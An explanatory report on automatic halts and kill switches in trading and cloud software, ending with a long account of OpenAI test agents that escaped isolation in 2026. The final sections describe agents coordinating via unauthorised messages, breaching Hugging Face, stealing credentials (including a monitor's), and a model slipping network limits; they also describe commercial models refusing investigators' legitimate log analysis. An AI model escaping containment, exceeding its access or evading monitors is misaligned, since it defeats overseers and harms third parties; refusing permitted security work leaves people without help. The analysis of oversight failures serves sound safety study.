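The emails went to a group of staff before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alarms and people generally did not read them. The $2 million limit was the closest thing Knight had to a circuit breaker. Its unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at that limit would have taken effect almost at once. Knight might have needed a looser limit to avoid false alarms, because the account also held positions from other sources, but at that rate even a $100 million limit would have stopped SMARS in under a minute.

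Instead, Knight relied on people watching a screen. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but the screen did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account mixed positions from several systems, nobody could quickly tell which one was responsible. Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when they passed a profit-and-loss limit, but SMARS had nothing similar. SMARS did cap how far an order's price could be from the market price, but not for orders that arrived before the opening, including the 212.

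Knight had a warning ten months earlier, in October 2011, when a smaller failure cost it nearly $7.5 million. One of its desks had accidentally used test data in live trading. Knight changed that desk's system and added a line to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

### Why the exchanges' halts did not stop Knight

The market-wide rule in force at the time halted trading only if the Dow fell by 10%. Knight was buying some stocks and selling others in similar amounts, so the effects of its trades on an index would largely have cancelled out.

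The single-stock pauses introduced after the Flash Crash halted some of the affected shares. In a statement quoted by the law firm CMS (2012), SEC chair Mary Schapiro said they had helped limit the damage. But each pause stopped only one stock, so SMARS could keep trading the others. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. A pause required a move of that size within five minutes, so one spread over 45 minutes might never have triggered it.

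Knight could not undo most of its trades. City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades* reported that the NYSE found irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six. One was Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the day before and reached $14.76. According to the Daily Maverick, the NYSE cancelled only trades at prices at least 30% away from the opening price. The exchanges followed cancellation rules written beforehand, which they had not done after the Flash Crash. Schapiro said this gave the market certainty, though it left Knight to bear the loss.

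### The Market Access Rule

Knight was already under a legal duty to have limits of this kind. The SEC had adopted its Market Access Rule, formally Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. As the Federal Register's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) explains, it covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange and those that let customers trade through their connection. It has four main requirements:

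- Automatic checks must reject orders that look mistaken because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones.
- The checks must also reject orders that would take a customer or the firm past a credit or capital limit set in advance.
- The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of the checks, a requirement on which SEC staff gave further guidance in 2014, according to Mondaq.
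- The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

The rule contains no figures. It asks for "appropriate" limits and "reasonably designed" controls, and each firm decides what those are.

The SEC found that Knight had violated every requirement on this list except direct control. Knight ran most of its checks before orders reached SMARS, so they could not catch errors that SMARS produced. Its limits were not linked to anything that could block an order. Knight also lacked a complete written description of its controls, adequate procedures for installing code, and any guidance on when staff should disconnect a faulty system.

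The yearly review should have exposed these gaps. But Knight's compliance staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, which could not reveal missing controls, and nobody considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, which is weaker than certifying that it complied. The chief executive did not notice this drafting mistake. Eight senior employees had signed a report with similar wording, and all of them believed the firm was compliant.

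Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under the rule, and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls (SEC, 2013). The trading loss was almost forty times the penalty, so Knight already had a strong financial reason to prevent such an accident. A larger fine would probably not have made its reviewers ask better questions.

### The European duty to cancel every order

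The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have automatic limits and a kill switch that can cancel unexecuted orders on every exchange they use. A firm must also know which algorithm, trader, desk or client is behind each order, which Knight's staff could not work out on the day. ESMA's guidance on *Kill functionality* allows a firm with several trading systems to use a combination of switches and procedures instead of a single button, as long as one decision can withdraw all its orders, or any group of them, at once.

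This power alone would not have saved Knight. Most of the damage came from orders that had already traded, and SMARS would have replaced any that staff cancelled. The regulation therefore also requires arrangements for shutting down the algorithm itself. Another provision, which fits Knight's failure even more closely, requires the system to disable an algorithm automatically after it has repeated itself a set number of times, and to keep it disabled until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This gives the firm a trigger and a restart rule that do not depend on anyone finding the fault first.

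Firms test these controls every year. They run a stress test outside live trading, using twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume they handled in the previous six months, to check that their controls, including the kill switch, still work. They separately test their emergency plans, which must cover when to use the kill switch and how to shut down without disrupting the market. From time to time they must also check that staff with enough authority can reach each other outside trading hours. As at Knight, the review is largely internal. The firm's risk managers write the annual assessment, its internal auditors check it if the firm has any, and senior management approves it.

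The tests can show that a switch works under heavy load, but not how soon someone will use it. In May 2021 a program at Citigroup's London trading arm began sending orders for one stock about 600 times a second. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, the exchange, rather than Citigroup, noticed the problem at 2.27 p.m. Citigroup's support staff asked a trading desk for approval and cancelled the parent order by 2.45, after it had generated more than a million child orders. Four months earlier, Citigroup had switched off a check that it thought redundant, and a software bug had disabled the control against duplicate orders at the same time. The monitoring staff received no alarm because the control that should have raised it was off.

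### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

A much larger error followed at the same firm on 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain. A trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value, which created an order for $444 billion. The trader checked one figure on the screen, which should have shown the basket's value. But a data feed had failed and the system had used a price of −1, so the figure was −58 million, which looked right to the trader.

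Citigroup's system had hard blocks, which cancelled an order and which the trader could not override, and soft blocks, which displayed a warning that the trader could dismiss. The FCA traced the basket through both.

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as the trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancel orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trader dismisses the warnings and the rest goes on | 291 | $196 billion |
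| Trading system rejects orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Selling begins, then automatic controls suspend orders | 242 | $163 billion |
| No control suspends these orders before the trader cancels | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Total sold on European exchanges | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The warnings appeared at 8.56 a.m. in a single box with 711 lines, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. By the PRA's count, 65 of the lines were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The trader could dismiss all the soft ones together without reading them, and did. A last box showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

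An algorithm began selling the shares in small pieces, which were to be spread over the day. Within five minutes an index of European shares outside Britain was just over 4% below its previous close. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Its staff were phoning other desks and checking the news to find out why the market had dropped. The trader noticed a strange figure in another system, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the rest of the sale at 9.10. A second monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, and that team sent its first email about the problem at 9.31. Citigroup lost $48 million, and in 2024 the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

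### Blocks and warnings

The hard blocks stopped more than half the basket without anyone understanding what had gone wrong. The rest got through because the blocks applied to each stock separately. The limit was $2 billion an order, about 34 times the value of the whole basket the trader intended to sell. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the total value of a basket since 2013, and by 2022 that limit was $4 billion. London had only a warning, set at $100 million. On the day, that warning could not calculate the basket's value, and a line near the bottom of the list showed that data was missing.

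The FCA concluded that a hard limit like New York's would have cancelled the whole basket. That seems right, since the last box did add up the orders, but a limit that lets an order through when it cannot calculate the value would have failed as the warning did. Citigroup added the $4 billion limit in London eleven days after the error. A mistaken basket of $3.9 billion could still pass it, though the algorithm would sell that amount far more slowly.

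A warning works only if the person who receives it reads it, doubts the order and has time to check. People who dismiss harmless warnings every day will probably dismiss a serious one too. After a smaller error in November 2020, a Citigroup trader explained that problems with market data and price limits frequently triggered warning boxes. The bank's auditors had also found that year that nobody monitored whether traders were right to override warnings in this system.

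ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance that grew out of a review after the May 2022 crash, distinguishes hard blocks from warnings by who can override them. If the trader or the trading desk can release an order, the control is not a hard block, whatever the firm calls it. Hard blocks are compulsory, and ESMA strongly recommends warnings at lower thresholds as an earlier signal. It suggests making traders do something before they can dismiss a warning, such as retyping the order's details. In Citigroup's case, retyping 58 million into the correct box might have exposed the mistake. ESMA also expects firms to compare the running total of child orders with the parent order, which would have caught Power Peg.

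A hard block can stop a genuine order, so firms need a way to release one. The EU regulation allows this for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, if the risk managers verify it and a designated person authorises it. This slows the release, because the trader has to convince someone else. Changes to the limit itself need the same protection. The PRA found that between January 2020 and February 2021, traders in another part of Citigroup had made about 985 changes to a limit on the size of price quotes without the required approval, which they did not know they needed.

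Limits can also become too loose without anyone breaking a rule. One of Citigroup's controls suspended an order if the stock's price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed it for two years. The control suspended only eight orders on 2 May 2022, and Citigroup returned the threshold to 5% four days later. ESMA now expects firms to review their limits periodically and count how often each one triggers. An overly tight limit is easy to spot from a high count, but a low count could mean either that the limit is too loose or that nothing has gone wrong.

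## Stopping faulty updates in cloud software

Knight's faulty installation involved eight servers at one firm, but a company that runs software for others over the internet can send a faulty change to millions of machines within minutes. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, two internet security companies, both caused large outages with changes, including the use of a kill switch, that skipped the gradual release they already used for their main software.

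### The software circuit breaker

A large website consists of many programs that call each other over a network. If a shop's payment service stops responding, every call to it waits until a time limit runs out, and the waiting calls use up memory and connections that the rest of the site needs. One slow service can bring down others in this way. Michael Nygard's book *Release It* popularised a circuit breaker for this problem, according to *Circuit Breaker* (2014), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website. The breaker is a small program that sits between the caller and the service. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* gives it three states, named after electrical wiring:

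- **Closed:** calls pass through, and the breaker counts the failures. If too many calls fail within a set period, it opens.
- **Open:** the breaker refuses every call immediately until a timer runs out.
- **Half-open:** the breaker lets a few trial calls through. If they succeed, it closes and full service returns. If any of them fails, it opens again and restarts the timer.

Microsoft (2025) lists default settings for one of its programming tools under which the breaker opens for five seconds if there were at least 100 calls in 30 seconds and 10% of them failed. Suppose the shop makes 200 payment calls in 30 seconds and 20 fail. The breaker opens, and for five seconds customers immediately see a message that the shop will take their payment later. Then the breaker lets a trial call through. If it fails, the shop waits another five seconds. At night, two failures in ten calls would not open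 the breaker, because the 100-call minimum prevents false alarms when there are too few calls to judge by.

The trial stage is a restart rule, and the program resumes service when it finds that the trial calls have succeeded. Unlike a 15-minute halt of the US stock market, which ends on schedule even if its cause remains, a software breaker first tests whether the fault is gone, risking only a few calls. Operators still have to choose the waiting time well. If it is too long, the breaker keeps refusing calls after the service has recovered, and if it is too short, the breaker keeps switching back and forth. Microsoft also recommends giving administrators a manual override.

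### Staged release and automatic rollback

Staged release keeps a bad update from reaching every machine by sending it to a small group first. A circuit breaker does not prevent this spread, though it contains a failing service. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes how the company uses staged release for new software. The responsible team decides beforehand which measurements will show that the release has failed, how quickly it should spread and what to do if it fails. Cloudflare's own employees get the new version first, followed by a growing share of customers, starting with those on free plans. If the measurements look wrong at any stage, an automatic rollback restores the previous version without waiting for a person.

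Staged release works only if the fault appears during the early stages. Knight installed its software gradually but got no warning, because the orders that triggered the fault arrived only after the installation was finished. Staged release also takes time, which leaves customers exposed for longer when an update protects them against an attack already under way. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both released new software in stages but sent out small, frequent changes to settings and data everywhere at once.

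### CrowdStrike's update of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches customers' computers for signs of attack. The company released new versions of Falcon in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent small data files specifying what Falcon should look for. In *An Outage Strikes* (2025), a hearing record from the House Committee on Homeland Security, CrowdStrike executive Adam Meyers said that the company released 10 to 12 of these updates a day and that they went to all customers "in one session".

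One of the files released on 19 July required Falcon to check a 21st piece of information, but Falcon supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the program used to check files before release was also designed for 21. Earlier files had accepted any value in the 21st place, so Falcon had never needed to read it. The new file made Falcon try to read past the end of its data, which crashed Windows.

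CrowdStrike released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the file affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines grounded flights and hospitals cancelled operations. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the 8.5 million first and checked the results, about 85,000 machines would have crashed.

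Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it, but did not repair those that had already crashed. Part of Falcon loads early while Windows is starting, to catch malicious programs that also start early. A crashed machine could therefore load the bad file again and crash before it could download the good one. CrowdStrike advised customers to restart on a wired network, because wired networks connect faster than Wi-Fi. If that failed, someone had to remove the file by hand, and encrypted machines might also need a recovery key. Automated repairs began on 22 July, and about 99% of machines were back online a week later.

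CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages, first internally, then to customers who opt for early delivery, then to others. Customers can also wait longer or refuse an update, although Meyers warned that they would then lack the latest protection. Eric Swalwell, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, pointed out that Symantec, another security firm, had crashed customers' machines with a faulty update in 2007. Symantec then began releasing updates gradually and built a way for machines to return to a working state automatically after an error.

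Unlike staged release, that automatic recovery would have helped the machines that had already crashed. When a congressman asked how CrowdStrike would avoid such a difficult recovery in future, Meyers talked about customers' new control over when they receive updates.

### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, speeding up traffic and blocking attacks. One of its programs estimates whether each visitor is a person or a bot, using a file that lists the traits to consider. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, describes how a change to database permissions filled this file with duplicate entries. The program could handle at most 200 traits and normally used about 60. It detected that the new file exceeded the limit, but crashed instead of rejecting it and keeping the old one.

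Every five minutes, Cloudflare generated a new file from a database and sent it to its whole network. Engineers were changing the database one part at a time, and only the changed parts produced bad files. Because each file went to the whole network, changing the database gradually did not contain the fault. The network kept failing and recovering as good and bad files alternated, which made the cause harder to find and led staff to suspect an attack. Errors began at 11:28 UTC. Staff stopped new files at 14:24 and had restored most traffic by 14:30, using an old file.

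Some of Cloudflare's own tools depended on the network that had failed. Customers who were not already logged in could not change their settings, because the control panel's login page relied on a Cloudflare service that was down. After the repair, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the control panel for another 50 minutes. A half-open stage is meant to prevent this kind of overload.

### The kill switch of 5 December 2025

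In November, Prince promised improvements that included more "global kill switches" for turning off features. Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare caused another outage by using an existing kill switch.

Cloudflare (2025) published an account the same day. Engineers were gradually releasing a change to protect customers from a newly disclosed weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites. They noticed that an internal testing tool did not support the change. Customers' traffic did not depend on the testing tool, so the engineers turned it off with a kill switch that sent a new setting to every server within seconds.

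Cloudflare had used this kill switch several times before, and staff followed the standard procedure. But they had never used it on a rule whose action was to "execute" another set of rules. The software skipped the rule, as intended, but then tried to read the result that the rule would have produced. The missing result caused an error because of a bug that had been in the code for years. Websites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors from 08:47 UTC until staff had reversed the change at 09:12.

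Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes the company as harmed by a system designed to improve reliability. Cloudflare used the kill switch when there was no emergency. The testing tool it turned off was not affecting customers, so engineers could have turned it off in one data centre first. In a real emergency, a kill switch may have to act everywhere at once, so staged release cannot protect against faults in the switch itself. Operators have to test the switch beforehand on every type of rule it might need to stop, which is likely to be harder with AI agents because their actions vary more. The yearly load tests that European trading firms run on their kill switches would probably have missed Cloudflare's bug, because the bug depended on the type of rule and not on the amount of traffic.

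### What Cloudflare promised and what it did

After the November outage, Cloudflare planned to release settings in stages, but it had not finished when the 5 December outage occurred. It then temporarily stopped making changes to its network. On 19 December, it set a deadline of the end of March 2026 for putting settings through the same staged release as software, making programs respond safely to bad data, and giving the right staff emergency access to the tools they needed. Cloudflare's own security controls had kept people from reaching those tools in both outages.

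The repair work itself caused an outage on 20 February 2026. Some customers use their own internet addresses on Cloudflare's network, and engineers had automated the removal of addresses that these customers no longer wanted. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that the new program requested addresses awaiting deletion but left a value blank, so the server returned every address and the program began deleting them all. It had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 address blocks when an engineer stopped it. The company promised a circuit breaker to stop changes that were too fast or too broad.

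| Outage | How the fault spread | Time to stop the cause | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | To all customers in one session | 78 minutes | About 10 days for 99% of machines |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | New files to the whole network every five minutes | 2 hours 56 minutes | 5 hours 38 minutes |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | To the whole network within about a minute | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
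| Cloudflare, February 2026 | Through customers' addresses over 50 minutes | 50 minutes | 5 hours 7 minutes |

Recovery was quickest in December because reversing one setting restored everything. The other faults left crashed machines, deleted settings or services that needed restarting, so repairs had to continue after the cause was stopped.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* completion report, published in spring 2026, slightly after the deadline, says the work is done. A new system called Snapstone releases settings in stages, monitors the results and rolls back automatically. If a program receives a file it cannot read, it keeps using the last good one. If there isn't one, it lets traffic through with reduced checks or blocks it, whichever is safer for that service. More than 200 staff practised emergency access in a drill on 7 April. AI reviewers check new code against mandatory rules drawn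 from past failures.

Cloudflare believes that these changes would have prevented both 2025 outages. This is plausible because staged release would probably have exposed each fault while it affected only a small share of traffic. But the company says only that "most" internal changes to settings now go out gradually. It also did not mention systematic tests of its kill switches, or whether it had built the circuit breaker it promised in February.

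### Post-mortems as a form of review

Cloudflare's accounts are post-mortems, written explanations of what failed and what the company will change. Many software companies try to make theirs blameless, which means looking for faults in systems and procedures instead of punishing the people who made mistakes. These companies expect staff who don't fear punishment to be more open about what they did. Cloudflare's accounts give the sequence of events to the minute and include some of the faulty code, but do not name the engineers.

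A published post-mortem can serve as a post-halt review and appear much sooner than a regulator's report. Cloudflare published accounts of its 2025 outages on the day each occurred, and CrowdStrike released its full analysis in 18 days, whereas US exchanges have six months to report on a market-wide halt. But no outside authority set the questions or the deadline for the companies' reviews.

The detail also lets outsiders check the company's work. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on the firm's own monitoring, also dates the start of the November outage to about 11:30. In *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, Hochstein (2026) could tell from the code published in February that the programmers had tried to narrow their request but had written it in a form the server misread. Readers can also catch errors in the accounts. Tuber and Trumic wrote that the February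 outage lasted 6 hours and 7 minutes, an hour longer than their own timeline shows. Public promises are easier to follow up, too. After the December outage, The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare’s latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)* went back to the list of improvements from November.

A company reviewing itself can still avoid the most awkward questions. CrowdStrike's analysis explains the mismatch between 20 and 21 inputs at length, but its finding on staged release is a single sentence recommending the practice. It does not explain why CrowdStrike staged the release of new versions of Falcon but not of these files. That was a decision about acceptable risk, probably made by managers, and a review that avoids blaming individuals can easily leave such decisions out.

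Congress learned little more. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Committee Examines CrowdStrike Processes in First Congressional Hearing* (2024), members asked for the chief executive, but the company sent Meyers, whose job was tracking attackers. The committee's chairman later asked in writing how many complaints about quality control CrowdStrike had received from employees in the past year. The company replied that it considers "a range of feedback" and gave no number. It had hired two outside firms to review its code and release process, but as their client it also had a say in what they examined. The SEC published its order on Knight a year after that failure, but traced the problem up to the wording of the chief executive's certificate.

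## OpenAI's late halt of July 2026 and the rules written after it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI began stopping the test on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended. Its staff had seen signs of trouble since May. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published on 26 August.

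The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and use security weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it with some of its usual safeguards switched off to find out the most its models could do. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents stuck on those 198 looked for the answers elsewhere. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

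### The warnings before the breach

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face, and two more to notice afterwards what they had done.

| Date | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging unauthorised messages with others, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI records no halt |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
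| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of a shared internal service | They took the service offline and rebuilt it, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | The security tool raised another alert | Responders began stopping the runs over five hours later |

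The clearest missed chance to halt the run came on 27 June, when on-call staff decided to let it continue. Responders already knew that the agents were communicating through an internal service and using it to reach other parts of the network. OpenAI does not explain the decision. The alert may have been easy to dismiss because agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like attackers. The run also continued by default, so anyone who wanted to stop it had to justify doing so.

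On 5 July the responders shut down the compromised service, kept a copy of its storage, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weakness the agents had used. But they treated the event as a security fault to repair. The leaders of the response did not know about the agents' messages or understand their significance, although the team in May and the responders in June had both seen them. No rule required anyone to pass that knowledge on.

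The rebuilt service came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours later, agents reached the internet again by another route. OpenAI had restarted the tests after fixing the known fault, without asking why its agents kept looking for ways out. A software circuit breaker would have let a few trial runs through first and checked the results. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, but was not running them on these tests.

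OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. The same day, it wrote in a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that the signals "should have" done so. The second wording is fairer, given what the responders knew in June.

### Hugging Face's halt and OpenAI's

The agents broke into Hugging Face on Saturday 11 July. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one machine to holding administrator access across several groups of machines. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's detection system uses a language model to sort real warnings from the many harmless ones, and a combination of these warnings exposed the break-in. Staff then closed the weakness, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines.

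OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement, on 21 July, that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its own systems by the time the two companies' teams made contact. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed related to the test, according to an account in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

Hugging Face could shut the agents out but could not stop them, because they were running on OpenAI's computers. It did not know whose agents they were. In 2012, the exchanges had likewise been able to block Knight Capital's program but not stop it.

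Better planning could also have prevented a problem in the response. Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruders, but they refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to a model that anyone can download and run, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the days it would usually have taken. The company now advises others to choose and check such a model before they need it. It also changed its alarms so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

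OpenAI's halt followed an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July about unusual use of internal accounts. At first nobody connected the alert with ExploitGym or Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. During that time, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the security tool that had raised the alert. An agent solved its assigned task at 17:34, three minutes before the first stop.

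Like OpenAI's responders, Knight's staff had looked for the fault while the faulty system kept running. OpenAI's responders had less excuse for investigating before halting, since they had traced similar activity to the same test three weeks earlier. A rule that stopped all hacking tests after any unexplained security alert would have caused little disruption, because no customer depended on the tests.

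The halt then widened in stages:

- On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running at all and cut off outside network access for this type of research workload.
- By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down every workload using the research model's family.
- On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it.
- On 29 July staff found and shut down one more version from the same family, which had seen little use.

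It therefore took ten days to find and stop everything. This suggests that OpenAI had no single control for stopping a model wherever it was running, like the kill switch that European trading firms must have.

Whatever an agent has stored remains after the agent is stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that on 19 July a different model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's systems. A restart rule for AI agents therefore needs to cover removing such material as well as making repairs.

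Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) called OpenAI's monitoring inadequate, noting that the company learned of the breach a week late. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a policy memo Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien wrote before the technical report came out, suggested that Congress ask whether OpenAI had rules for escalating such incidents and whether staff had followed them. The technical report answers only part of this. It shows that OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, but does not say whether the plan called for a halt in June or July.

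### The pause-by-default rule

OpenAI announced new rules on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and added details eight days later. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which check the agent's actions and reasoning for problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system finding a concern.

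If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop.

In the technical report, OpenAI lists finished and unfinished work together under the heading "Changes made". Separating them gives a less complete procedure.

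| Part of the procedure | Operating in August 2026 | Still planned |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Signs of a likely violation of a critical security boundary | Severity levels that set the response to other misbehaviour |
| Authority | Paged teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real violation in 30 minutes | Written rules on who may pause, isolate and restore systems |
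| If nobody responds | No automatic stop | Termination of the test after a short period |
| Scope | The activity that caused the alert | Tools to stop every run of a given type, agent or test |
| Restart | A separate check of each workload | Rules on who approves a restart |

OpenAI's long-term goal is fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. In August, the procedure still relied on people to answer the page and act, and even if everyone met the targets, an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and the pause.

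The term "false positive" in the rule is also ambiguous. It could mean that the agent did not do what the monitor reported, or that it did but the responders consider it harmless. If responders may clear an alert for the second reason, staff could repeat their mistake of 27 June, when the alert was accurate but they saw no need to stop. The research team, which takes part in the decision, may also be reluctant to interrupt its own experiment. OpenAI could reduce both problems by letting only the safety or security team clear an alert, and only if the reported action did not happen or someone had authorised it beforehand.

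The monitoring covers all evaluations and reinforcement learning that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. For Astra, a more capable model then in development, OpenAI extended the monitoring to every use with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

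OpenAI applied its restart process before it published these rules. Right after the incident, it paused its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then decided separately for each workload whether to let it resume. Many workloads were still paused in mid-August, and OpenAI gave safety research priority in moving to the new, more secure environments.

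This is slower than restarting everything at once, but it avoids the mistake of 7 July, when OpenAI restarted the whole programme of hacking tests after a single repair. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, until smaller runs had produced more evidence that the models behaved as intended.

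The published plans do not require staff to preserve evidence before making repairs or to review each halt by a set date, both of which belong in a full halt procedure. In this case OpenAI did both, keeping the compromised service's storage and publishing its technical report 36 days after disclosing its role, but nothing commits it to do so again.

### Whether the new system would have caught the breach

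According to OpenAI, the monitoring it had in place by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is possible because agents regained internet access at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, more than 76 hours before the first confirmed leak of data from Hugging Face's internal systems, at 04:38 on 11 July. An alert two days after agents regained access would still have come more than a day before that leak.

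However, OpenAI tested the monitors on an incident it had already studied. For its review of past runs, it deliberately improved their ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour that had occurred in July. If the deployed version includes those improvements, catching the July incident is weak evidence that it would catch an unfamiliar one. OpenAI also did not say how many false alarms the system would have raised over the same days. In a test where agents are supposed to attack software, a monitor could catch every real escape by raising an alarm on almost every run, but staff would soon ignore its alarms.

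Nobody outside the company has confirmed the claim. OpenAI gave two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says that their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well its safeguards worked or its planned fixes, and that they did not see its technical report before publication. A comment on a LessWrong copy of the post, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, quotes their full report as saying that OpenAI originally planned for them to spend two days on its premises, then invited them back twice because the data had gaps.

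The larger problem is that the claim is only about paging staff, not about halting the run. OpenAI's staff received alerts on 27 June and 5 July, well before the breach, and the tests were running again by 7 July. An earlier page in July would have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the run. The pause-by-default rule makes that more likely, but it did not exist in July. Monitors can also miss dangerous behaviour, because the reasoning a model displays does not always reflect what it is doing.

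### The first real test, on 20 September

The new system faced a real escape within about a month. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was learning to answer difficult questions without the internet found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot for help. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should then have ended the run, but it failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

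The monitors therefore did better than their 30-minute target, which gives OpenAI's claim about July some support. The halt did much worse: if this alert belonged to the most severe class, the August rule required a pause within 30 minutes of the page unless staff could show the alert was false, and the run lasted about five times as long. The person who acknowledged the alert may have assumed that the automatic shutdown had worked. If so, adding the automatic shutdown delayed the manual one. A second alarm that sounds if a run is still active a minute after an attempted shutdown would guard against this.

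OpenAI permanently stopped that run and decided to retrain the model from scratch. It also paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. As quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, OpenAI explained that its safety argument for the training had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Once the first assumption had failed, OpenAI could not rely on the same argument for its other runs.

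This time, when OpenAI announced the pause, it said it would resume training after confirming that it had closed the gap and making further attempts to break its own defences. It had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, and some succeeded. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they found, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October. The restart conditions were much better than those of 7 July because they required tests for unknown escape routes as well as the known one.

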